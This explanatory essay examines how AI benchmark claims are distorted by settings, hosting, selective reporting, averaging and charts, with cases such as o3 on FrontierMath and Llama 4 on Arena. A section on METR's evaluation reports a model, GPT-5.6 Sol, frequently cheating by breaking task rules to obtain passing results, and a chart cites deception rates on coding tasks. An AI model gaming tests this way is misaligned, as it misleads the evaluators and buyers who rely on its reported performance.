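Prompt and temperature made little difference when Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, a modern open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores were between 74% and 80% across several prompts and temperatures, and Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it repeated a run without changing anything. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a single run at 77% has a standard error of about 3 points.

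Older models may have been more sensitive to settings such as the prompt and temperature. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, whereas Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI believes the settings explain the difference but couldn't confirm this, because testers often don't report them.

Instructions about the answer format can distort scores more. In Epoch AI's runs, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four choices. They had failed to write their answers in the required format, and the scoring program gave those answers no credit. A vendor whose own model handles a format well could lower a rival's score this way without noticing.

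### Effort, tools and scaffold

The effort setting matters much more than the prompt. Artificial Analysis ran Astra at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index:

| Effort | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds 9 points and 3.5 minutes, while raising it from extra high to max adds 2 points and doubles the time. A vendor that reports only the max score hides that buyers could get within 2 points of it in half the time. The index has probably changed since September, when OpenAI listed Astra at 61.2 in its launch table.

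Higher effort can sometimes cost less, though. In ARC Prize's runs of Astra with its standard scaffold, maximum effort scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while medium effort scored 38.6% and cost $48,090. Low effort scored 17.5% and cost $38,166. The model probably needed fewer moves when it reasoned longer before each one.

Tools can change what a benchmark measures. A model that can run Python code may calculate an answer that it would otherwise have to derive. OpenAI (2025) reported that, with Python, o4-mini had a single-attempt score of 99.5% and o3 had one of 98.4% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. It warned readers not to compare these scores with those of models that had no tools. Another company can easily leave out such a warning when it copies the scores into its own table.

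A scaffold combines prompts and tools, so it can affect scores more than either alone. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch AI thinks weaker models depend more on the scaffold. If so, testing all the products with the same basic scaffold can exaggerate the strongest one's lead.

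Even the programming interface between the test software and the model can affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. The Chinese company MiniMax found a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, which simulates customer service. According to its methods notes, Epoch AI used the older interface for OpenAI's models, so its independent scores for them may have been slightly too low.

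In tau-bench, a second AI model plays the customer, and its mistakes can cause the tested model to fail. When OpenAI launched o3, it included results with GPT-4.1 as the customer, because GPT-4.1 followed instructions much better than GPT-4o. A reader comparing two tau-bench scores therefore needs to know which model played the customer in each.

### Limits and unfinished runs

A limit on time, text or the number of turns can stop a model before it finishes. On OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI used the lower figure in its launch table and explained in a footnote that customers using maximum effort would not face the turn limit. But OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that it does not sell for Sol. Astra's lead on this test is either 33.5 or 27.5 points, depending on which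 Sol score is used, and neither comparison exactly matches what a customer could buy.

OpenAI also removed the six-hour limit from ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, for Astra and Sol. In its footnote, it mentions no such change for the Claude models. OpenAI says its models are fast enough that the limit makes little difference. If so, it could have kept the limit with little effect on its scores, and the comparison would have been cleaner.

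Testers must also decide what to do with runs that never produce an answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 at high effort answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score is 82% if the unanswered puzzles are left out and about 30% if they count as failures. At medium effort o3 scored 53%, so more effort appears to help under the first rule and hurt under the second. ARC Prize kept the high-effort result off its leaderboard because o3 had answered too few puzzles. It added that the 82% probably overstated the model's ability, since earlier answers were more often correct than later ones.

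Testers sometimes leave out tasks that their own computers can't run. OpenAI excluded 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from its o3-mini and o3 evaluations for this reason. o3-mini scored 48.9% on the other 477, which corresponds to about 233 solved tasks. Its score on the full benchmark would have been between 46.7%, if it failed all 23, and 51.2%, if it solved them all, a range wide enough to reverse a close ranking.

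### The service hosting the model

Many companies host the same open-weight model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at some hosts and below 40% at others, according to The Decoder.

Some hosts refused requests when busy, returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised limit. One host didn't receive the effort setting for gpt-oss correctly, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers. The lowest scores therefore reflect unreliable service as well as poor answers. In its regular testing, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

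Epoch AI concluded that the host caused the most variation, especially for open-weight models, and that the scaffold mattered most among the choices in setting up the benchmark itself. This ranking is rough because Epoch AI measured the effect of hosts mainly on a science quiz and the effect of scaffolds on programming tasks. Buyers of a closed model have fewer hosts to choose from, so the scaffold and effort setting are likely to matter more for them.

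Hosts also served new models worse than established ones. An independent test of an open-weight model in the first days after its release can therefore underrate it, and so can a vendor that tests a rival's model through a bad host. Before testing anything new, a careful tester tries to reproduce one of the maker's published scores, using the maker's own service as a reference where possible.

### o3 and FrontierMath

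Several of these settings changed at once in the best-known dispute over an AI company's benchmark score. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3 and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own results, which put the model at about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025).

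Chance cannot plausibly explain a reporting gap of 15 points. Even if each test had used only 150 problems, the standard error of the difference would have been about 4.3 points. But the two tests differed in at least three other ways:

- **Model.** OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general.
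- **Computing.** OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model did not offer the amount of computing that the preview had used to reason.
- **Problems.** Epoch AI used an updated version of FrontierMath with a different number of problems.

ARC Prize's results suggest that the first two differences were large. On its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Both models were tested on the same semi-private set of puzzles, so different puzzles cannot explain the drop. However, training may explain some of it, because the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and OpenAI did not train the released model on it directly.

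Tools also make scores harder to compare. In January 2025, between the two o3 results, OpenAI reported that the smaller o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it used Python. OpenAI called the figure provisional, and its chart showed only scores without tools. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes o3-mini as unable to solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and suggests that the way OpenAI drew out the model's abilities partly explains the mismatch.

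OpenAI also had a closer connection to the benchmark than most people realised in December. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except those for a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was still preparing, where it would get only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

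*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and argues that such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. This is a fair criticism of the secrecy, but Epoch AI kept the right to test any model and used that right to publish a result that embarrassed its funder. OpenAI's access alone also cannot explain the gap, since training on the problems would probably have helped the released model too.

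Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have benefited from its access by comparing versions of a model on them and keeping the best. Epoch AI could not share the problems with rival developers unless OpenAI agreed in writing. In January 2025, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems, according to The Decoder.

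Both scores also came from a flawed test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42% of the benchmark. Neither 25% nor 10% is therefore a precise measure of how much research mathematics o3 could do.

OpenAI most likely reported a real result for a model and an amount of computing that it never sold. The December score was reasonable evidence of where the research was heading, but it was far too high as a guide to the product that customers received four months later.

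### The Grok 3 chart

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, the company published a chart of AIME 2025 scores that set majority-vote results from 64 attempts for its own models beside a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. An OpenAI employee objected to the use of majority voting, and Data Phoenix compared the models' single-attempt scores.

| Model | Single-attempt score on AIME 2025 |
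|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% |

OpenAI's o3-mini therefore led when every model had one attempt. The order of o3-mini and Grok 3 mini is uncertain, because the 4.6-point lead is worth only about one and a half of AIME 2025's 30 questions, and o3-mini's score came from the website MathArena rather than from xAI's own tests. Even so, the chart made xAI's models look better by comparing them on unequal terms.

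Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's launch charts for o3-mini did include majority-vote scores from 64 attempts, but showed them as shaded regions, and the accompanying text compared OpenAI's models with one another. That precedent justifies publishing a majority-vote score, but not comparing it with a competitor's single attempt. xAI had at least published its own single-attempt scores in the same announcement, which let outsiders correct the comparison quickly.

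xAI did not need the mismatch to make a good case. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

### Counting runs in which the model cheated

AI models sometimes get a passing result by breaking a test's rules, and the tester has to decide how to count those runs. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, passes 50 within the rules, passes 20 by breaking them and fails 30. Its score is 50% if the tester counts the 20 rule-breaking runs as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the tester discards them.

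The choice had a far larger effect when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

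| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A time horizon is more sensitive than an ordinary percentage because it depends heavily on the longest tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model appears to succeed at most of those five, the estimate has to extend far beyond anything METR tested.

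The rule also affects how Sol ranks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had earlier put at 16 hours or more. Sol's estimate is below that if cheating counts as failure and well above it under either of the other rules.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who wants the task done as requested. But it can underestimate a model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

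METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two testers who use the same counting rule could still get different results.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review covered confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The published estimates, which include 11 and 270 hours, at least let readers see how much the result depended on the rule.

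Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, compared scores on other tests with and without shortcuts and found inflation of 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons cover only cases in which a shortcut was available, so they do not show how much a typical published score is inflated.

### Maximum or default settings

Vendors have good reasons to test their products at maximum settings. A customer with a hard problem may pay for more reasoning, and low settings can hide an ability that matters for safety as well as sales. Epoch AI recommends a common scaffold for comparing models, but thinks measuring the limits of what AI can do requires the leading commercial scaffolds.

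Default settings are closer to what most buyers get. When OpenAI launched o3-mini, ChatGPT used medium effort unless a paying user chose the high version. The highest scores in the launch charts, however, came from high effort. OpenAI notes that its Astra results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because ChatGPT has different instructions and tools. The case for maximum settings is weakest when customers cannot buy them, as with the December version of o3.

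Choosing the best setting separately for each benchmark creates another bias. OpenAI did this for Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score, 99.9%, came from high effort, while the max setting scored 98.6%. Forlini reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists had listed 98.6%. The change is small, but if six settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations too high. A rival's score from a single reported run isn't inflated in this way. A customer who picks one setting also can't expect to get every score in the table.

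A comparison is fairer when each product gets the same budget. Suppose model A costs $2 per attempt and solves 60% of tasks on the first attempt, while model B costs $0.50 and solves 40%. For $2, B gets four attempts and could solve up to 87% of the tasks, if the attempts are independent and the buyer can recognise a correct result. If the buyer can't, A remains the better choice for anyone who can afford it. The vendor should therefore state how the product or its user picks the final answer.

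Equal budgets are not always practical, because prices change and some buyers care more about speed. A vendor can instead report every product's results at its default and maximum settings, with the cost and time of each. OpenAI did part of this for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. Because the times were reported, buyers can see that Astra did not get its higher score by working longer.

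## Choosing which results to publish

A firm preparing an announcement usually has more results than it needs. Its engineers have tried several versions of the product, run many benchmarks and perhaps calculated more than one kind of average. Selective reporting means choosing which of these results to publish based on what they show, and it can occur even when every published number is correct.

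A firm can choose which version of its product to enter, which tests to show, and how to average and graph the scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed AI models. It converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place.

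That score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta did not release. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), several testers noticed that Maverick performed much worse outside Arena. The leaderboard's organisers, then known as LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The experimental version came fifth in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. The organisers then tested the public version, which came 32nd.

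A fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models in that part of the ranking had nearly equal scores. But a developer who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one voters had liked.

Meta had disclosed part of this. Its announcement mentioned the experimental version, and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that readers were not told the result did not apply to the free model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and they promised to tighten their rules.

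Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied this and blamed the models' uneven quality on hosting services that were still setting them up. That might explain some early complaints, but not why Meta had entered a special version.

Yann LeCun made his remark about "fudged" results in a Financial Times interview as he left Meta. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta itself later admitted using specialised,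 unreleased versions to raise its scores.

A firm that reports a different specialist model for each test can produce a table that no single model could match. Suppose a firm has three versions, and each scores 80% on a different one of three tests and 60% on the other two. Every version averages about 67%, but a table of the best scores shows 80% in every row.

### Private testing on Arena

Meta had also tried many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. Arena let developers test such models under invented names and see their scores privately.

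Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which makes AI models that compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they had started the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. Their ties to Cohere are a reason to check their claims carefully, but also gave them access to data that most outsiders lack.

The study covers about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the private models, the researchers collected 5,864 contests of their own and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They found ten from Google and none from a university. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it is sometimes wrong and a few identifications are based on a single reply. The researchers never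 saw the private models' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta had gained.

Instead, they estimated the possible gain in two ways. In one, they simulated a developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best score. The paper's summary puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, but a later passage puts it at about 50 points from 20. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain.

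The other estimate came from Arena itself. In March 2025 the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

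LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both estimates. The organisers calculated that private testing would raise a score by only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that the effect would disappear as new votes came in. They objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

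LMArena denied favouring large developers, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025. Singh and colleagues counted only six, and say that Cohere had tested none before their experiments. Even a policy open to everyone can favour developers that know how to use it and have as many as 27 versions to enter.

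### Lucky scores and better models

A version can get the highest score because it is better than the others or because it happened to get favorable votes. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these two effects as one.

Luck is easy to calculate for versions that are equally good. If the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it. For closely matched models and no ties, the standard error of an Arena score is roughly 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The expected gain from luck alone is therefore small:

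| Equal versions tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the last row. Luck alone would add 100 points to the score of the best of ten versions only if the standard error were about 65 points, which is the uncertainty after about 30 votes. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, so the simulated gain of 100 points requires real differences in quality between the versions.

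In practice both effects occur together. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 points, and the best of them will be about 34 points above the average (1.54 × 22.4). Real differences account for 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%, of that lead. The winning version is therefore about 27 points better than average, and its score is about 7 points too high.

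LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that only the part of the gain that comes from luck is a problem, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. This is right if the developer releases the winner. The 27 points are then a real advantage, at least for users who share Arena voters' preferences. The same gain would have been misleading for Maverick, because Meta released a different model.

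A real gain on Arena can also be narrow. Choosing the version voters like best may favour long answers and emoticons over accuracy, just as tuning a compiler to one program can leave others no faster. Singh and colleagues add that a developer whose models are slightly worse on average can overtake a better rival by privately testing many versions while the rival enters only one.

The experiment with identical copies is weaker evidence than it first appears, but LMArena's objection does not refute it. The copies' scores differed by 17 points, which is unsurprising given margins of error of about 20 points. Selective publication works because of such chance differences. A firm that published only the higher score would have moved past four competitors without improving its model.

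Private testing may also help developers by giving them data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, using training data that was 0%, 30% and 70% Arena contests. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard, the three versions beat a comparison model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their MMLU scores fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI grader and a fixed set of questions, so the result cannot be applied directly to a leaderboard where people vote on answers to new questions. However, 7.3% of the leaderboard's questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

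The two sides also disagreed about who received the data. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of implying it was 8.8%. The study's figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but less open licences gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has done neither. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. A later edition, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Once a public model enters testing,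 however, its developer cannot stop the test or prevent publication of the score.

Arena is now better protected against a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

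Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. In 2025 the organisers had promised this only for developers testing more than ten versions at once, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rules apply to all developers but don't specify how many new votes are required.

If Arena keeps the old votes, new ones only gradually reduce the part of a score that came from luck. For example, if a score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will reduce the error to about 7. Using only the new votes would remove it at once. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records such a recalculation in July 2026, when Arena dropped all votes for Claude Fable 5 from before July 1 from four leaderboards, but gives no reason.

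The rules also address a complaint about retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. If voters' questions change after a model is removed, its old results can distort the remaining models' scores. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

### Omitted tests and tasks

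Choosing among tests can help a vendor much more than choosing among equal versions. Suppose two products are equally good, each has an even chance of winning any test, and the tests are independent. A vendor that names four tests in advance will win all of them one time in 16. A vendor that runs 12 tests and then picks four for its table needs to win only four of the 12, which will happen 93% of the time.

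Amazon launched Ergo with results from nine public benchmarks and three internal tests. If it had published only the internal results, Ergo would have appeared to beat every open rival on everything.

It is harder to prove that a firm has hidden a bad result, because outsiders rarely know which tests it ran. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collects 5,371 scores that developers published for 354 model configurations. The scores cover 148 benchmarks, but the average configuration has scores on only about 15 of them, or 10.3%. Artificial Analysis, which tests models itself, has filled in 64.2% of the scores in a table with 14 benchmarks.

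Most of the empty cells probably have innocent explanations. Many benchmarks appeared after the older models, some are expensive, and image-recognition tests don't apply to text-only models. But with so many gaps, vendors have plenty of room to choose which results to publish, and a missing row will not look suspicious.

Lin and Lin also found that using more of the published scores improved predictions. They ranked the same models twice, once with ten selected benchmarks and once with every suitable one, and compared both rankings with results they had held back. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with the ten benchmarks and 0.84 with the full set. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that a buyer should look beyond the few benchmarks in a launch table, even when those are well known.

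OpenAI had a good reason to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified. The decision removed a comparison that favoured a rival, Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest published score, but OpenAI announced the change and published its evidence. When a vendor drops a benchmark between launches without saying so, readers cannot judge its reasons.

A firm can also leave out part of a test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, just above the 74.5% that Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier. OpenAI had used 477 of the 500 tasks, as it had for o3-mini, while Anthropic had used all 500. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed the other 23 tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. It would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of Claude. OpenAI disclosed the smaller set in a note, but the two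 percentages were too close to tell which model had done better.

### Averages that change the winner

A vendor with several scores has to decide how to combine them. One common method divides each score by a reference product's score and averages the ratios. The choice of reference product can determine which product wins. In this invented example, the scores are tasks completed per minute.

| | Product A | Product B | Winner |
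|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 10 | 20 | B |
| Test 2 | 40 | 25 | A |
| Average ratio, with A as reference | 1.00 | 1.31 | B, by 31% |
| Average ratio, with B as reference | 1.05 | 1.00 | A, by 5% |
| Geometric mean of the scores | 20.0 | 22.4 | B, by 12% |

If system A scores 10 and 40 on two tests and system B scores 20 and 25, B's ratios to A are 2 and 0.625, which average 1.31. A's ratios to B are 0.5 and 1.6, which average 1.05. Each vendor could therefore use its competitor as the reference and correctly calculate an average that shows its own system winning. An ordinary average gives too much weight to large ratios, since doubling a score raises its ratio from 1 to 2, but halving it lowers the ratio only from 1 to 0.5.

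The geometric mean treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite. The geometric mean of B's ratios to A is √(2 × 0.625), or 1.12, and that of A's ratios to B is √(0.5 × 1.6), or 0.89, the reciprocal. B therefore scores 12% higher whichever product is the reference. Using a third product as the reference would give the same result, because its scores cancel out. This is a good reason for SPEC to use the geometric mean in its processor benchmarks.

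The geometric mean still doesn't show which product will finish a buyer's own work sooner, because that depends on the mix of tasks. For 100 tasks of each type, A needs 12.5 minutes and B needs 9, but if the buyer has 1,000 tasks of the second type instead of 100, A needs 35 minutes and B needs 45. Buyers who know their mix of work should add up the times for that mix instead.

AI companies more often average percentages, which avoids the reference problem but still lets a vendor give a skill extra weight by including several similar benchmarks for it. Lin and Lin measured this effect by adding copies of some benchmarks to their collection. The copies contained no new information, but when all benchmarks were weighted equally, they moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63 places.

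### Missing error margins and misdrawn charts

Vendors often drop the margin of error when they copy a score into an announcement. Arena publishes a margin for each model, but Meta's Llama 4 announcement, as quoted by Willison, gave the experimental Maverick's score as 1417 with no margin. Readers could not tell whether its second place was secure or whether several models were effectively tied. Even with the margin, they would not have known that the public version was a different model.

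Charts can mislead even when the numbers printed on them are correct. In its GPT-5 launch presentation, OpenAI showed a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores in which the bars for two older models, o3 (69.1%) and GPT-4o (30.8%), were the same height, though GPT-4o's should have been less than half as tall. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning (52.8%) was also taller than o3's.

These errors made GPT-5 look better compared with o3, but carelessness is a more likely explanation than deceit, because another chart in the same presentation made GPT-5 look worse. That chart gave GPT-5 a deception rate of 50% on coding tasks, while OpenAI's written announcement gave 16.5%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a "mega chart screwup", and the charts in the written announcement were correct.

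A more common way to exaggerate a lead is to start the vertical axis above zero. On an axis that started at 86%, the bar for Claude 3 Opus's MMLU score (86.8%) would be twice as tall as the bar for GPT-4's (86.4%). On an axis that started at zero, the bars would look almost the same height. Starting above zero is sometimes necessary to make a small but real difference visible, and the chart should then include error margins so readers can tell whether the difference is real.

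### Claims to be state of the art

Vendors and researchers often turn a first place into the claim that a product is "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined how well such claims would hold up on ten public AI leaderboards. Oh compared the leading models in pairs, using up to 20 models from each leaderboard, and checked whether the one with the better average passed three tests:

- **Size.** The average lead must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead from task to task.
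- **Consistency.** The model must win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability.** Reversing the result must require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

A model can have the best average score while losing on most tasks. Suppose it beats its rival by 10 points on one task and loses by 2 points on each of four others. Its average lead is 0.4 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, and removing the one task it won would put its rival ahead.

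Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails at least one test. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% to 75%. The table gives five of the ten results.

| Leaderboard | Type of task | Number of tasks | Fragile comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions for language models | 57 | 39% |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks for language models | 21 | 44% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
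| TSFM-Bench, average error | Forecasting | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75% |

The last two rows use the same forecasting models and datasets. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes much more weight, so one unusual dataset can decide the ranking. On HELM MMLU, the top two models were less than 0.1 points apart. Fragile comparisons were most common among the top ten, where firms are most likely to claim first place. The share of fragile comparisons stayed about the same whether Oh used seven of the 57 subjects or all of them, perhaps because many subjects test similar abilities.

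Across all ten leaderboards, about 52% of the comparisons were fragile. That figure depends on which leaderboards Oh included. Three come from one family of tests for tabular data, two come from the same forecasting benchmark, and all five have high rates. On both leaderboards for general language models, most comparisons passed. The definition is also strict in that a comparison that passes two tests easily still counts as fragile if it fails the third.

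A first-place result can fail a test and still be true. A buyer with varied work may reasonably want the model with the best average, even if it loses on most tasks. Oh accepts this and asks only that authors describe the result accurately, for example by writing "ranks first on this benchmark" and giving the share of tasks the model won. A vendor already has the score for every task, so it could do this without running anything new.

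Oh also cites Roque and colleagues, who found that the choice of datasets alone could make a large share of forecasting models appear best. A vendor that chose its tests after seeing the results could pass all of Oh's checks, because the checks use only the tasks the vendor included.

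## What independent testing of AI companies' claims has found

Medical researchers have studied sponsors' influence on product comparisons for more than twenty years. A drug company that pays for a trial against a competitor's drug makes many of the same choices as a vendor running a benchmark. It picks the competing drug, sets its dose and often decides which results to publish.

### Drug companies' comparisons

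*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined company-funded trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. Two physicians read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names and doses masked and judged which drug had done better. The sponsor's drug won in 27 (90%). Some of these results contradict one another. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, all five of Eli Lilly's trials favoured its drug Zyprexa (olanzapine) over Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone), while three of Janssen's four favoured Risperdal.

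Doses were one likely cause. Risperdal works best at roughly 4 to 8 mg a day, and larger doses bring more side effects without more benefit, but some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped Zyprexa at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Reports also tended to limit unfavourable results to a brief sentence at the end or omit them. Heres and colleagues considered most of these biases subtle and could not prove that any had changed a result.

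Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compares company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on how well the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference, and company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping the people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment.

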